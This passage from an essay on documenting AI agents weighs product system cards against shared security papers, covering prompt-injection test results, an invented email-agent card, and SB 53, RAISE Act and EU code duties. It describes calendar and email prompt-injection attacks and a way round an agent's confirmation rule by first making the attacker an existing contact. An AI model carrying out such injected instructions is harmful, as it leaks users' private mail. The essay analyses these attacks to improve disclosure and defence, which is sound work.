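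System cards also go out of date, whereas a principle such as limiting an agent's powers will probably still be good advice in five years. OpenAI introduced its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models, partly in response to this problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company explained that system cards share safety metrics at launch, while it would update the hub periodically.

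The principle stays valid because it contains no facts about a product that could change. But measurements in a shared paper go out of date as quickly as those in a card, and Google has already replaced the models in its 2025 study. An old card at least has a product and a date on it, so readers can see that it may no longer apply. A change log like the one in the GPT-6 Astra card is a better way to handle outdated information than leaving out the product.

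The last argument for shared papers is that they help other developers. Google wrote the Secure AI Framework for that purpose, and the reviewer on Shostack + Friends Blog recommended the agent security paper as a template. Such help matters most to customers who build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents by filling in templates. Neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributes, so HubSpot can't write a card for every agent its customers create, and those customers need general advice about permissions and confirmations.

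HubSpot could still publish a card for the platform. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze agents need approval for actions by default, but that agents triggered automatically can work without it. A security firm had tried to break into the system, but the annotators found no published method or results. The approval rules and the security test would both belong in a card. Google has less excuse for not publishing a card for a finished agent like Spark, because it chooses the model, the built-in tools and the confirmation rules.

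### The case against

The main argument against relying on shared papers, made by Staufer and colleagues, is that an agent's risk depends on its own tools, permissions and memory. They warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance, and they want tests to target the tools in use.

In the Gemini study, adding a warning to the prompt stopped most of the calendar attacks. If two products ran on that model and only one included the warning, the attack could work about 15 times as often on the one without it. A shared paper that gave only one success rate would mislead the users of one product.

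A defender of shared papers could reply that a company can test a few typical setups, such as an agent that only reads mail and one that also sends it, and publish the results together. This would be an improvement if each product's page stated which setup it used. But the company couldn't test every setup, because ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and Google's Tasks in Gemini connects to more than 50 outside apps. The same limit applies to product cards, so in either case the company would have to pick the most dangerous combinations to test.

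It is also hard to check whether a release follows a principle. This objection is a reconstruction, though it resembles Samadi's demand that outsiders be able to trace a safety claim to its evidence. An agent that can do everything except delete its owner's account literally satisfies the principle that agent powers must have limitations. The claim that an agent always asks before sending email is easier to check, because a single email sent without asking would disprove it. Willison could test Watch Mode in Atlas because OpenAI's security chief had described what it should do, but the description wasn't precise enough for a clear result.

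Google could fairly answer that its principles were never meant to describe a particular release. But people deciding whether to use a product still need to know whether Google followed those principles when building it.

A general paper also can't explain why a company accepted a product's remaining risk, because it doesn't cover a specific release decision. Samadi considers documentation stronger when an outsider can reconstruct how the tests, the defenses and the remaining risk led to that decision. In one of Samadi's examples, a report on the model Muse Spark, Meta found that the model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but judged that the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. A skeptic can question that judgment because Meta published it.

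A system card doesn't guarantee such an explanation. OpenAI gave none for prompt injection when it released ChatGPT agent. A company may also leave out its decision to accept a known risk because it worries that a written record will be used against it in court. But these problems don't make a shared paper any more likely to include the decision.

### The charge of "safety-washing"

Staufer and colleagues see "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'" in the industry, in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but disclose only selected evidence about the risks. They don't explain why they call this form weaker, but perhaps it is because a company can reassure readers without publishing anything false. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model, while disclosing little or nothing about the agent built on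 it.

The charge fits some of what Google has published, such as its card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which reports the model's skill but not its resistance to attack. It doesn't fit the Gemini study, in which Google published some very bad results. Staufer and colleagues were also writing about the whole industry, and the charge fits OpenAI's launch of Atlas with another product's card at least as well.

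Selective disclosure doesn't prove an intention to mislead. Skill benchmarks are widely available and easy to compare, while testing a complete agent against adaptive attackers takes more work and may produce embarrassing results. Companies would probably publish more skill results than security results even if nobody planned it, but customers would still lack the security evidence they need.

System cards can mislead in the same way. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, warns that they can turn open questions into neat categories and make a table look more conclusive than its methods justify. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent would have misled readers this way if it had included only the best injection result. A company that publishes product cards therefore still has to include the bad results.

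### A short product card that cites shared papers

A company could get most of the benefits of both kinds of document by publishing a short card for each agent that cites shared papers and reports only what differs. Samadi does not consider a set of documents inherently weaker than one long report, and thinks it may be clearer if readers have a stable way to navigate it. For Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind published a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. The arrangement fails when people see only the short card and the important evidence is elsewhere.

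Companies already combine documents in similar ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, with safeguards adapted to each, and its cards for ChatGPT Images build on earlier versions.

Suppose a company has an agent that manages calendars, and in June it gives the agent access to email. The model stays the same. With invented details, the new card might look like this:

| Part of the card | Cited from shared papers | Reported for this agent |
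|---|---|---|
| Version | The model card | Version 2, June 10; can now search, read and send mail |
| Risks | How indirect prompt injection works | Strangers can reach the agent by email as well as by invitation, and it can send private mail out |
| Defenses | How the classifier and policy engine work | Both on for all users; asks before writing to anyone the user has never written to |
| Tests | How the adaptive attacks work | With every defense on, private mail leaked in 6 of 300 test conversations |
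| Outside testing | – | The tester's name; two flaws found, both fixed |
| Remaining risk | – | The agent can write to existing contacts without asking; the company explains why it accepts this |
| Updates | – | Replaces version 1, whose test results no longer apply |

The right-hand column would fit on a page, and a customer could learn a lot from it. The measured leak rate is 2% over 300 conversations, so the true rate for attacks like these is probably between about 1% and 4%. A careful reader would also notice that an attacker could get around the confirmation rule by sending a harmless question, waiting for the user to reply, and then counting as an existing contact. The company's general paper on policy engines would not have revealed this weakness.

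The old test results no longer apply because version 1 had no tool for sending mail. Without one, an instruction to forward a private message would have failed no matter how easily it fooled the model.

The card has to cite a dated version of each shared paper. Otherwise, the company could revise the paper and change the meaning of every card that cites it without anyone noticing. The card also has to state which parts of the cited paper apply, which OpenAI didn't do when it referred Atlas users to the card for ChatGPT agent.

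Keeping such cards current would still take work, especially for an agent that gains new tools every few weeks. The company could run full tests only for changes that expose the agent to new outside material or let it do something hard to reverse. Adding access to email, for example, would do both. A cosmetic change, such as a new color theme for the calendar, would need only a line in the change log.

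### What companies owe the public

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has been insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. California, New York and the European Union already have rules on AI documentation, and OpenAI and Google have made their own promises, but these rules and promises mostly concern models.

| Duty or pledge | What it attaches to | Could a security paper meet it? |
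|---|---|---|
| Transparency report under California's SB 53 | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | Only if it contained the required facts about that model |
| Transparency report under New York's RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | The same |
| Model report under the EU code | Models with systemic risk | No, though the report may refer to other documents |
| OpenAI's pledge to publish its findings on severe risks | Each frontier model release | No |
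| Google's promise of a fuller agent security paper | Agents in general | Yes |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk across their frontier models and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. A company can't publish the shared framework in place of the model-specific reports.

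A security paper could serve as a model's transparency report if it contained the required facts and was published no later than the model's release. Google's agent security paper doesn't do this for any model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of what a mailbox owner fears. It covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. An attack that made agents steal $600 from each of two million users could qualify, but the theft of one user's passport number could not. The law bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this rule doesn't cover a misleading statement about when an agent asks for confirmation, although other laws might.

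The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

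Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York exempts companies that only build applications on other developers' models. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot would not have to publish a report for it. Google develops frontier models, but a new agent on an existing model would not need a report in New York or California. Neither state lists new tools as a change that requires a report, and both leave developers to explain in their frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require one.

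The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". According to the Commission's page about the code, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Companies that follow the chapter write a model report that would answer all seven checklist questions, but for a model rather than a product. The report describes the model's versions, its systemic risks and the defenses against them. It gives the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and a detailed justification for accepting the risk. If that justification no longer holds, the company must update the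 report, with a version number and a change log.

The code lists new tools and new integrations into AI systems among the possible reasons for an update, so it comes closer to covering agents than either state law does. A company that gave its agent access to email would have to ask whether the change seriously weakened its case that the model's systemic risks were acceptable. Companies must consider privacy risks, but a risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A flaw that exposed millions of mailboxes might qualify, but occasional thefts probably would not.

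A customer might never see the answer, because the full report goes to the EU's AI Office and companies publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) also has companies keep documentation of their models and give relevant information to businesses that want to build on them. When Google builds an agent on its own model, Google is also the business receiving that information.

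The code supports citing shared papers. A company may refer to information it has already given the AI Office, and may cover several models in one report if it can't explain its work on one without the others. The regulator accepts shared documentation as long as it can find the facts about each model.

OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release". The pledge is tied to models, although its list of past examples includes the agents Operator and deep research. OpenAI could therefore satisfy it for ChatGPT Work with the GPT-5.6 card, which came out the same day. Atlas needed a report under the pledge only if its launch counted as a frontier model release, and OpenAI didn't identify the model Atlas used. The pledge also doesn't cover ordinary prompt injection.

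OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. It defines systemic risk in terms of the company's most advanced models and includes the same thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The definition again excludes harms such as an agent forwarding a user's private email to a stranger.

Google's promises in its agent security documents are more general. Google could deliver the whitepaper that Díaz and colleagues promised without naming any product. Kotsovinos and Flynn said that security capabilities were rolling out, which does concern products, but their statement is too vague for a customer to hold Google to it.
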